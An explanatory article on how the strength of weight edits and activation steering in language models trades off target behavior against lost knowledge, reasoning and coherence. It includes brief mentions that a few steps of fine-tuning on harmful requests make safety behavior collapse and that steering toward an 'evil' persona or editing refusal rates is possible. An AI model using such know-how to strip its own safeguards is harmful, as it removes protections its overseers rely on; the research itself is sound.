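# How the strength of behavioral edits to language models affects their knowledge and reasoning

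## What a behavioral edit is and how its strength is measured

A behavioral edit is a change to a trained language model that is meant to affect how it behaves, such as its tone, how readily it refuses, or how often it agrees with the user, without affecting what it knows. Researchers make these edits either by changing the numbers stored in the model or by adding something to its internal computation while it runs. Both methods have a strength setting, which has no visible effect if it is too low and makes the model lose knowledge, reasoning ability or, in the worst case, the ability to write a sentence if it is too high.

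In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) added a direction that represents the Eiffel Tower to the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. The usable range also depended on the question. When asked for business ideas, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Newer and larger models break in much the same way. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) records an output from the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B that, under strong steering, begins with the same marker repeated four times and gives no answer.

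### Editing weights and editing activations

A language model's weights are its stored numbers. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. To process a text, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a new set of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations last only for that run.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write a layer as two additions, leaving out a normalization step:

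h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since all layers write to the same vector, anything a researcher adds at one layer carries into the later ones.

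Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, usually on a narrower set of examples. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning is hard to undo, while a user can turn steering down or off at any time.

Even so, fine-tuning can supply an adjustable edit. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the original weights θ₀ from the fine-tuned weights and call the difference a task vector, τ. They then add a scaled copy of it to the original:

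θ = θ₀ + λτ

The merging coefficient λ sets the strength of the edit. At λ = 0 the result is the original model, and at λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Values in between apply part of the update, values above 1 apply more than the full update, and negative values apply it in reverse. Ilharco and colleagues used a negative λ to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, which raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%.

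Merging applies the same formula to several task vectors at once, θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …), so that one model gains several behaviors or skills. Some methods give each vector its own coefficient.

For steering, the formula is

h → h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The usual recipe for v needs no training. In the version that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studies, Contrastive Activation Addition, the researcher runs the model on pairs of answers, one showing the behavior and one showing its opposite, and averages the differences between their activations. (Louapre's Eiffel Tower direction came from a sparse autoencoder instead, a second network that learns to break activations into recognizable features.) A negative α pushes the model away from the behavior.

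No general conversion turns a λ into an α, even though the two formulas look alike. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains part of the reason. A layer outputs x + F(x), its input plus what it computed. Fine-tuning the layer changes only F, whereas steering after the layer shifts the whole sum, so each can produce functions that the other cannot. A fixed steering vector also adds the same shift to every token's activations, while the effect of a weight change depends on the input.

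### Why raw coefficients are not comparable

The coefficient α multiplies a vector v, so it doesn't give the size of the edit unless the length of v is also known. Doubling v and halving α produces the same edit. A long task vector scaled by 0.5 can change the model's weights more than a short one scaled by 1.

Steering strength is also complicated by differences in the size of activations. Louapre measured them in Llama 3.1 8B and found that their typical length grows roughly in line with the layer number. Raj notes that their size also differs between architectures. A coefficient that works in one model can therefore fail in another. For Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration of a model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge, Anthropic reported coefficients of 5 to 10 times the feature's highest observed activation. The same rule would give a coefficient of about 25 to 50 for Louapre's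 Eiffel Tower feature, but Louapre got gibberish almost every time above 20 and could not explain the discrepancy.

A simple way to measure the strength of a weight edit is the norm of the weight change, ‖λτ‖ = |λ|·‖τ‖, which in the simplest case is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The norm takes very little compute and needs no test data, but it ignores the direction of the change, which also affects the model's behavior. When Ilharco and colleagues replaced their toxicity vector with a random one of the same size in every layer, the share of toxic outputs stayed at 4.8%.

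For steering, the corresponding quantity is relative strength, η. Raj defines it as the length of the added vector divided by the average length r of the unedited activations at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

In the Eiffel Tower case, Louapre added a vector of length 1 at layer 15, where activations are about 15 long. A coefficient of α = 8 therefore gives η = 8/15 ≈ 0.53, and α = 11 gives η = 11/15 ≈ 0.73. At layer 27, where activations are about 27 long, α = 8 would give only η = 8/27 ≈ 0.30, and reaching 0.53 would take an α of about 14. With a vector of length 4 at layer 15, α = 2 would be enough to reach 0.53.

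In these units, the strengths used in two separate projects roughly agree, though two projects are too few to establish a general rule. Louapre's best setting was about half the typical activation length. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) first searched at 0.4 times the typical scale of activations, as a compromise between an interesting effect and a coherent model. It then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and, for each feature, kept the highest one at which no more than 10% of outputs were incoherent.

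Relative strength describes the push at one layer, but some edits push at many. The Qwen3.5-27B experiment, for example, steered layers 0 to 15 together. Like the weight norm, relative strength also does not account for direction, which also affects the result. Raj compared learned steering vectors with random vectors of equal length. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the random ones raised it by about 0.1.

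Both norms measure what goes into the model. KL divergence measures what comes out, and so it applies equally to weight edits and to steering. If p₀ is the original model's probability for each possible next token and p is the edited model's, then

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p)

with the sum running over all tokens and the result averaged over a set of prompts. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible and an edit moves their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) ≈ 0.37. The choice of prompts matters here. Raj measures the divergence on prompts unrelated to the target behavior, to capture disruption that nobody asked for.

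The best evidence for using KL to measure edit strength comes from fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to classify both digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. KL from the original model, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%, and measures of activation change 52% to 55%. In language models, KL explained 71%.

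Later tests found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to only about a quarter of the variation, and finds cases where a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderate and positive for one training set but often negative for another, though each comparison had only six data points. All of these experiments compare separately trained models, not one edit at several strengths. KL is probably the most informative single number available, but measuring it does not replace testing what the model can still do.

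### Measuring capability loss

Capability loss is the drop in performance, relative to the unedited model, on tasks the edit was not meant to affect. When it results from training a model to be helpful, honest or safe, it is usually called the alignment tax. The size of the loss depends heavily on which test is used to measure it.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, the standard test of knowledge, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. It is a good test of whether an edit has damaged stored facts, but not of whether the model can still write. Izawa and colleagues steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters toward six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous". For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the models' free text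 had become incoherent. This is probably because the model only has to rank the correct option above the others once, without building on its own earlier output.

GSM8K, introduced by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems. They take several steps of arithmetic, so an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. Raj chose steering strengths meant to keep accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within 3 percentage points of the original, then ran GSM8K on the same edited models. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. This average is more reliable than the results for individual conditions, because each condition used only 64 problems, and in 42 of the 56 conditions the confidence interval for the change included zero.

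However, an edit can lower a model's GSM8K score by changing how it presents its answers, even if its reasoning is no worse. *Angular Steering* (2025), a study of steering by rotation, scored a small version of the test in two ways. One method took the last number in the response as the answer, and the other required a set format. The scores fluctuated with formatting.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in general. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of a text, so a perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. It is especially useful for detecting edits that change the target behavior by damaging the model's general ability to predict text. Ilharco and colleagues also tried to remove toxicity with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse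 on toxic text. Toxic outputs fell to zero, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion, whereas subtracting the task vector raised it only to 16.9.

"Perplexity" can refer to two different measurements. Ilharco and colleagues, like Raj, measured the edited model's perplexity on fixed, human-written text. Izawa and colleagues measured the original model's perplexity on the edited model's output, and found no clear relation between it and the quality of the writing. A phrase repeated over and over is easy to predict, so poor writing can have low perplexity. As Raj notes, perplexities cannot be compared between models with different tokenizers; only the change within one model is meaningful.

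For free text, researchers mostly ask a second language model to grade the output. Izawa and colleagues used a coherence score from 0 to 100 and checked the grades against human ones. This score detects gibberish, and it showed the collapse at lower strengths than IFEval, a test of instruction following, did. But it doesn't show whether a fluent answer is correct. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the correlation between judged coherence and accuracy was about 0.30 in both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The least coherent responses were right 30 to 35% of the time and the most coherent 70 to 90%. The paper treats this as evidence that incoherence and lost reasoning go together. On average they do, but a correlation of 0.30 leaves most of the variation between individual answers unexplained.

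Relying on only one of these tests is therefore risky, but narrow testing is common. *CapTrack* (2026), a framework for evaluating what models forget in training, finds that most earlier work covered only a small fraction of the relevant capabilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, most of them forms of steering, on 15 measures, including fluency, instruction following, MMLU and a harder mathematics test. The methods ranked differently depending on which measure of side effects was used.

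### The trade-off frontier

Running an edit at a range of strengths gives a series of points, each with a measured behavioral change and capability loss. The trade-off frontier (or Pareto frontier) is the set of edits whose behavioral change can't be increased without losing more capability. If one edit raises a behavior score by 10 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points, and another raises the score by the same amount but lowers accuracy by 4, the second is off the frontier.

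Very strong edits often produce less of the intended behavior than milder ones and do more damage to the model's capabilities. In Louapre's experiment, mentions of the Eiffel Tower rose between coefficients of 5 and 10 and then declined, because the model began printing the letter E over and over instead of writing about the tower. Every setting past the peak was worse on both measures than some milder one. Along the frontier, where no setting is worse than another on both measures, the best choice depends on how much capability loss is acceptable. This limit is called the capability budget (ε).

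Frontiers also allow a fair comparison of methods whose coefficients can't be compared directly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings for each of two training methods, then compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. However, a frontier's shape depends on the test used to measure capability. Most of the persona edits that Izawa and colleagues made would show almost no loss of capability on MMLU but a sharp drop on a measure of coherence.

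## Why loss grows with the size of a weight edit

Halving the coefficient of a weight edit usually cuts its effect on behavior roughly in half but reduces the drop in capability to about a quarter. This rule of thumb comes from approximating the model's loss (the average negative log-probability from which perplexity is calculated) near its original weights. It applies to fairly small edits, and only when the model already does well on the task being tested.

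### The local approximation

Let L(θ) be the loss on a task that has nothing to do with the edit, such as predicting encyclopedia text. The edit moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + λτ. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a smooth function near a known point, gives

L(θ₀ + λτ) − L(θ₀) ≈ λ(g·τ) + ½λ²(τᵀHτ)

The gradient g gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Multiplying each rate by the matching entry of τ and adding the results gives g·τ, the slope of the loss in the direction of the edit. The Hessian H is a table that records how the slope for each weight changes as that weight or any other changes. The product τᵀHτ reduces this table to one number, which measures how sharply the loss curves upward along τ.

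In a well-trained model the slope should be close to zero. Training works by moving the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it makes little further progress once the gradient is small. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, drop the slope term for this reason, and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) makes the same assumption. What remains is

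capability loss ≈ ½λ²(τᵀHτ)

Doubling λ therefore multiplies the loss by four.

The slope is never exactly zero, however, and the expansion leaves out higher powers of λ. Shu, Mu and Dai (2026) estimate both errors in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*. If the gradient's norm is at most some small number δ, the total error is of the order of δ‖λτ‖ + ‖λτ‖³. The δ term can outweigh the quadratic term for a very small edit, and the cubic term can for a very large one, so the λ² rule applies to edits of intermediate size. Suppose g·τ is 0.02 and τᵀHτ is 0.8. At λ = 0.05, the slope and the curvature each add 0.001 to the loss. At λ = 1, the slope adds 0.02 and the curvature 0.4, so ignoring the slope lowers the estimated increase in loss by about 5%.

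### Why behavior grows more slowly than the loss

The target behavior follows a different pattern because the model has not yet learned it. At θ₀ the loss on the fine-tuning examples still has a clear slope, and fine-tuning moves the weights down it. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives an exact result for the simplest case. After one gradient descent step on all the training data, the task vector equals the negative gradient of the fine-tuning loss times the learning rate. Moving along τ therefore lowers the fine-tuning loss in proportion to λ, at least at first. With longer fine-tuning, the relation between the task vector and the gradient becomes approximate, with an error that depends on the curvature and the square of the learning rate.

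Some indirect evidence that behavior changes linearly with the size of an edit comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high scores from a second model that predicts human preferences. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence is zero for an unedited model and never negative, so its slope is zero at λ = 0 and it grows with the square of a small edit's size. Its square root is therefore a rough measure of that size. The evidence is indirect because training changes the weights in varying directions, whereas λ scales one fixed direction.

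Suppose, then, that an edit at λ = 1 raises a behavior score by 10 points and costs 4 points on an unrelated test. If behavior grows with λ and the cost with λ², the other settings follow:

| λ | Behavioral change | Capability loss | Loss per point of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |

Increasing the size of the edit from 0 to 1 causes a loss of 4 points, and increasing it from 1 to 2 causes a further loss of 12 for the same gain in behavior. On this account, even a small edit causes some loss, and each extra point of behavior causes a larger loss than the one before.

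### Why two edits of equal size can differ in cost

The length of an edit does not determine its cost because H differs from one direction to another. Watts and colleagues separate the two by defining the directional curvature

κ(τ) = τᵀHτ / ‖τ‖²

which turns the capability loss into ½λ²‖τ‖²κ(τ). Take a model with only two weights, where the loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. An edit of length 1 costs 50 if it changes only the first weight and 0.5 if it changes only the second. An edit of 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second also has length 1, and it costs ½(100 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64) ≈ 18.3.

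Real models show contrasts at least as large. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters equal distances in different directions. They tracked scores on MMLU, GSM8K, a coding test and a safety test. Moving the weights in random directions barely changed the scores over a considerable distance. In the worst direction they could find, the models lost every measured capability at the smallest distance plotted.

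Fine-tuning directions fell in between, and the damage they caused depended on the training data. For Qwen2.5-7B, the direction toward its official long-context version behaved much like a random one. A direction from one pass over Alpaca, a set of general instructions that differs more from the model's earlier training data, damaged the model at shorter distances. Ten training steps on harmful requests gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Each test has its own loss function and therefore its own H, so an edit that barely changes one capability score can still do severe damage on another test.

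Shu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They compare an ordinary gradient update with one that estimates the gradient by trying random directions, and scale both to the same expected squared length. On average, the randomized update causes less forgetting than the ordinary one if the ordinary update points in a direction of above-average curvature, and more if that curvature is below average.

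The original model's training also affects the curvature. Watts and colleagues pretrained small models with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favors weights where the loss stays low under small changes to them. They then fine-tuned these models and ordinary ones on code until both had learned it equally well. In models with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining and by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining. The sharpness-aware models' loss was flatter in the direction of fine-tuning, so the smaller rise was not simply due to their weights moving a shorter distance. Using the method only late in the training of a 1-billion-parameter model cut the drop in benchmark performance after mathematics fine-tuning by 31%, but did not help after fine-tuning on music data.

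The evidence conflicts on whether longer pretraining makes models easier or harder to edit safely. Watts and colleagues found that curvature along fine-tuning directions rose during pretraining, so later checkpoints forgot more. Chen and colleagues found that the region in which random weight changes do no harm widened during training. Both could be true, since the first result concerns loss along fine-tuning directions and the second concerns benchmark scores along random ones. The first probably applies better to scaling a task vector, but it comes from much smaller models than people usually edit.

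The increase in loss is still hard to calculate in advance. The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The curvature along a single direction can be computed without the full matrix, as Watts and colleagues did for their 60-million-parameter models. Approximations that take less compute can be very inaccurate. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used one that treats each weight separately to estimate how much new knowledge could be written into a model, and the estimate was off by a factor of up to 383. Testing the edited model at one or two strengths is a safer way to find the constant in front of λ².

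### From weight updates to activation shifts

Much of the evidence on edit strength comes from steering, so it matters whether those results say anything about weight edits. For a small enough edit there is a direct connection. A single matrix W turns an activation h into Wh. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, the output becomes

(W + λΔW)h = Wh + λ(ΔW h)

Adding λΔW to a layer's weights W is the same as leaving W unchanged and adding the vector ΔW h to the layer's output with strength λ, where h is the layer's input. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, ΔW h depends on the input.

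The MLP in a modern transformer is more complicated because it contains a nonlinear function φ. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* analyzes the common version

MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where W_g, W_u and W_d are matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write a_g for W_g h, a_u for W_u h, and m for φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u, the vector that reaches the last matrix. Steering the input by Δh changes the output by

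W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

with an error of the order of ‖Δh‖². Fine-tuning the three matrices changes it by

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

with an error of the order of (‖ΔW_d‖ + ‖ΔW_g‖ + ‖ΔW_u‖)². The brackets have the same form. Where steering has W_g Δh, fine-tuning has ΔW_g h, and likewise for W_u. The difference is the term (ΔW_d)m, which comes from changing the last matrix. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* recommends steering after the MLP to make up for it, and preferably after the whole layer, because the MLP's output is only 40 to 70% as large as the layer's.

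Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the connection to turn a weight edit into a steering vector. They treat the activations h at some layer as a function of the merging coefficient. For a single task vector and an input x, their formula becomes

h(x, λ) = h(x, 0) + λ ∂h/∂λ + r, with ‖r‖ ≤ ½Mλ²

The derivative ∂h/∂λ at λ = 0 is the rate at which the activations first change as the weight edit grows. M depends on how much that rate changes between 0 and λ. Averaging the derivative over many prompts gives a fixed vector v, and adding λv to the activations approximates the effect of the weight edit. With this v, the steering strength α and the merging coefficient λ are equal, at least for small edits.

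Averaging over prompts adds a second error, since the weight edit would have moved each prompt's activations by a different amount. Kunda and colleagues show that the average squared gap between the true derivatives and v is at most D²Q²/2, where D is the largest distance between any two sampled activations and Q is the maximum rate at which the derivative changes with the input. As λ shrinks, the remainder r becomes negligible relative to the effect of the edit, because r shrinks with λ² and the effect only with λ. The averaging error also shrinks with λ, so it stays the same fraction of the effect however small λ is.

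Approximating a weight update with a steering vector can lose much of the behavior. Kunda and colleagues fine-tuned three models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, then tested every combination of the three styles. Merging the weight updates produced the intended styles 78.2% of the time, and steering vectors derived from the same updates did so 42.6% of the time. A merging method designed to keep the approximation accurate raised these figures to 79.9% and 46.4%. The best of five other steering methods reached 30.3%. Some of the gap between merging and steering may not come from the approximation, because merging changed every layer and steering acted on only one.

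Steering can come much closer to full fine-tuning when the shift can vary with the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* trained input-dependent adjustments and reached accuracy within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, on average across tasks and models. Using the same shift for every prompt therefore seems to lose a good deal of accuracy.

A steering experiment can thus suggest which way a small weight edit will push the model, provided that the vector matches the weight update. It can't supply the coefficient at which the weight edit will break the model, because breakdown happens at strengths where the neglected terms are large. Nor does a match in behavior guarantee a match in capability loss. (The loss from steering has a theorem of its own, stated for cross-entropy.)

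### Where the quadratic rule fails

The approximation can fail for large edits because it uses only the slope and curvature at θ₀. Watts and colleagues tested it on their 60-million-parameter models after fine-tuning them on code. For each model, they compared ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the total change in weights, with the actual rise in loss. The formula was accurate after fine-tuning with low learning rates. At higher rates, and for models with longer pretraining, it usually overestimated the rise.

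Treating the formula as an upper limit on that basis would be risky. The test compared separately trained models, not one task vector at several strengths, and loss can also grow faster than the formula predicts. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) scaled an update to a robot policy back to 0.6. The loss in task success fell from 42 points to 3, while the λ² rule gives 15. Between 0.6 and full strength, then, the loss grew faster than λ².

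Accuracy scores pose a different problem because they change in steps. Suppose an edit lowers the probability a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from 0.70 to 0.45, while the next most likely option has 0.30. The loss on that question more than doubles, from 0.36 to 0.80, but the model still gets it right. A slightly stronger edit may reverse the order of the two options, and the model then loses the whole mark. Averaging over many questions smooths the accuracy curve only if the model starts getting them wrong at different edit strengths.

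Chen and colleagues found that benchmark scores stayed exactly the same within a certain distance of the original weights, a region they call a basin, and collapsed beyond it. In the same models, measures that use the probabilities directly changed smoothly. The basin was wider in larger models and hard to see in one with half a billion parameters. They argue that it isn't just a side effect of right-or-wrong scoring, since the models often changed their wording and still reached the correct answer. Whether or not they are right, a benchmark that shows no drop at λ = 0.5 is a poor guide to what will happen at λ = 1. The 1, 4 and 16 points in the table above best describe the loss itself. On an accuracy test, the same edit might lower the score by 0, 1 and 50 points.

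### Models that still have something to learn

The slope term matters again when the model is not at a minimum for the task being tested. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that curvature dominates forgetting only if the original model is already close to a local optimum on the task. Pretraining brings the gradient near zero for the whole mixture of training text, but not necessarily for each subject, because an upward slope on legal text can cancel a downward slope on code. Later training for chat also moves a model away from the minimum for general text.

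If the edit happens to point downhill on the test task, capability improves before it gets worse. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) works this out for the average loss over a model's training data. If g·τ is negative and the curvature is positive, the lowest loss lies at

λ* = −(g·τ) / (τᵀHτ)

With g·τ = −2 and τᵀHτ = 8, the change in loss is −2λ + 4λ², which is −0.25 at λ = 0.25, zero at 0.5 and +2 at 1. Someone who measured only λ = 1 and applied the λ² rule would predict an increase of 0.5 at λ = 0.5, where the loss is unchanged, and would miss the improvement at 0.25. The best coefficient, λ*, also depends on the length of the task vector τ. If longer training doubles that length without changing the vector's direction, λ* roughly halves.

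When g·τ is positive, small edits increase the loss by more than the rule predicts. The increase is at first proportional to λ, so halving the strength of a weak edit removes only about half of the added loss. Estimating both terms requires measuring the increase at two different strengths.

### Low-loss paths between fine-tuned models

Scaling a task vector from λ = 0 to λ = 1 moves the weights in a straight line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Models along the line can perform badly even if both ends perform well. Crisostomi defines the loss barrier between two models of about equal loss as the highest loss on the line between them, minus the average loss of the two. If the barrier is near zero, the models are linearly connected, and merging them by averaging their weights does little harm.

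Models trained separately from scratch usually fail this test. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the midpoint between two such models often has a very high loss. This is largely because the order of neurons inside a network is arbitrary. For example, two working networks might each have one neuron that detects questions and one that detects negation, but in opposite order. Averaging their weights produces two identical neurons, each half question detector and half negation detector, so the averaged network can't distinguish questions from negation. A layer with d neurons has d! possible orders, so two independent training runs are very unlikely to produce the same one.

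Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model avoid most of this trouble because they start with their neurons in the same order and rarely move far. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023, *Rewarded soups*) used reinforcement learning to train copies of an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B toward different rewards, such as the completeness and factual accuracy of a summary, and then blended the weights of pairs of copies. The blends scored at least as well on each reward as the same mixture of the two copies' scores. For example, an equal blend of models that score 2 and 6 on some reward would score at least 4. The researchers also prove that this approximately holds if the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights and curve along the same axes, which is reasonable to assume only while the models stay close together.

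If the same condition holds between the original model and the fine-tuned one for an unrelated capability, then applying half of an edit reduces that capability at most half as much as applying all of it. This bound is weaker than the quarter given by the λ² rule, but it doesn't require the loss to be quadratic. The condition is still an assumption for knowledge and reasoning, because the experiments with LLaMA-7B measured the rewards used in training, not general capabilities.

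The condition does not cover coefficients above 1 or below 0, which move the weights past one of the two models and possibly out of the low-loss region. Such edits can still work. Ilharco and colleagues used a negative coefficient to reduce toxicity, and perplexity barely rose. But there is no trained model at the far end of that path, so only testing the edited model can show whether the edit went too far.

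## How steering strength changes a model's predictions

As steering gets stronger, most of the words it promotes become more likely up to a point, then less likely. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive this pattern for a simplified language model and then test for it in eleven real ones. They also show that the target concept as a whole keeps gaining probability, and that the model's predictions get worse on average as soon as steering begins.

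### The simplified model

The vocabulary is divided into several non-overlapping groups of tokens called concepts, such as lower-case letters and capitals. Each context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any concept. A token has one fixed probability of following any context from its own concept and a lower one of following any other context.

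The model stores a vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The model has no attention, stacked layers or normalization. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that these probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the training data. A small model they trained came very close, with a loss of 1.3318 against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

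They accept that the setting is unrealistic, since real contexts mix concepts and a trait such as dishonesty doesn't correspond to a fixed list of words. The simplified model does share a real model's last step, from a vector to a score for each token.

The steering vector v is the average h for some contexts from the target concept minus the average h for an equal number of other contexts. Its effect on a token z depends on the token's log-odds M(z), which is the average of log p(z) after the first set of contexts minus the average after the second. M(z) is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. If p₀(z) is the original probability, the steered probability is

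p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^{αM(z)} / Σ p₀(z′) e^{αM(z′)}

with the sum running over all tokens z′. Steering therefore multiplies each probability by e^{αM(z)} and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### A six-token example

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, A, B, 1 and 2, and the three concepts are lower-case letters, capitals and digits. After a context in capitals, the model gives A 60%, B 20% and the other four tokens 5% each. The other concepts follow the same pattern, so a context in lower case gives a 60% and b 20%. To steer from capitals toward lower case, v is the average vector for lower-case contexts minus the average for contexts in capitals. The log-odds are ln(60/5) ≈ 2.48 for a, ln(20/5) ≈ 1.39 for b, zero for the digits, −1.39 for B and −2.48 for A. After a context in capitals, the predictions then change as follows:

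| α | a | b | A | B | 1 and 2 (each) | Lower case in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 26.8% | 15.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 7.7% | 42.3% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 9.9% | <0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 3.6% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At α = 1, the model makes exactly the same predictions as it would after a lowercase context. Stronger steering concentrates nearly all the probability on a and lowers the probability of b, even though b also belongs to the target concept.

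### Why most tokens peak and then fall

The rate at which a token's probability changes with α is

p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token gains as long as its log-odds are above this average. But steering keeps moving probability toward tokens with high log-odds, so the average rises too and eventually overtakes almost every token. Tokens with lower log-odds peak sooner, which means that every off-target token peaks before any target token. In the example, B peaks at α ≈ 0.08, the digits at 0.5 and b at about 0.92. Only the tokens with the very highest log-odds keep rising at every strength, and those with the very lowest keep falling.

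The peaks also move with the context. After a context in lower case, the average log-odds are already above those of b at α = 0, so any positive steering makes b less likely. This supports the suggestion by Taimeskhanov and colleagues to adjust the steering strength to the prompt.

The target concept as a whole never declines. Its probability is

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r + ν(α))})

where r depends on the concept's probability before steering and ν(α) starts at zero. The slope of ν is the average log-odds of the target tokens minus the average log-odds of the rest. With a constant slope this would be the standard S-shaped logistic curve. In the example the slope falls from 3.9 at α = 0 to 3.2 at α = 1, which stretches the top of the S a little.

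Other concepts eventually lose all their probability under strong positive steering, but some gain at first. The digits in the example rise from 10% to 15.5% in total before they disappear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a concept containing neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds goes to zero under extreme steering in either direction. (A sentence in their discussion describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but their limit formula and its proof give zero.)

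Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive a similar S-curve from Bayesian statistics. They treat steering as a change in how probable a concept is before the model considers the prompt, and assume that the concept's log-odds shift in proportion to the steering strength. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as narcissism. For steering strengths not used in the fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated with the model's actual ones at r = 0.98. This strongly supports the S-shape, but comparing "yes" with "no" doesn't show when a model stops writing sensibly.

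### The average loss near zero strength

Cross-entropy is the loss used for weight edits above. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that it rises by

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½α² Σ π_j Var_j(M)

where π_j is the frequency of context j and Var_j(M) is the variance of the log-odds over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities after that context. The rise is quadratic, as it is for a small weight edit, but here the coefficient has a simple meaning. Steering is costly when it pushes some plausible next tokens up and others down. If all the plausible tokens have the same log-odds, it costs nothing.

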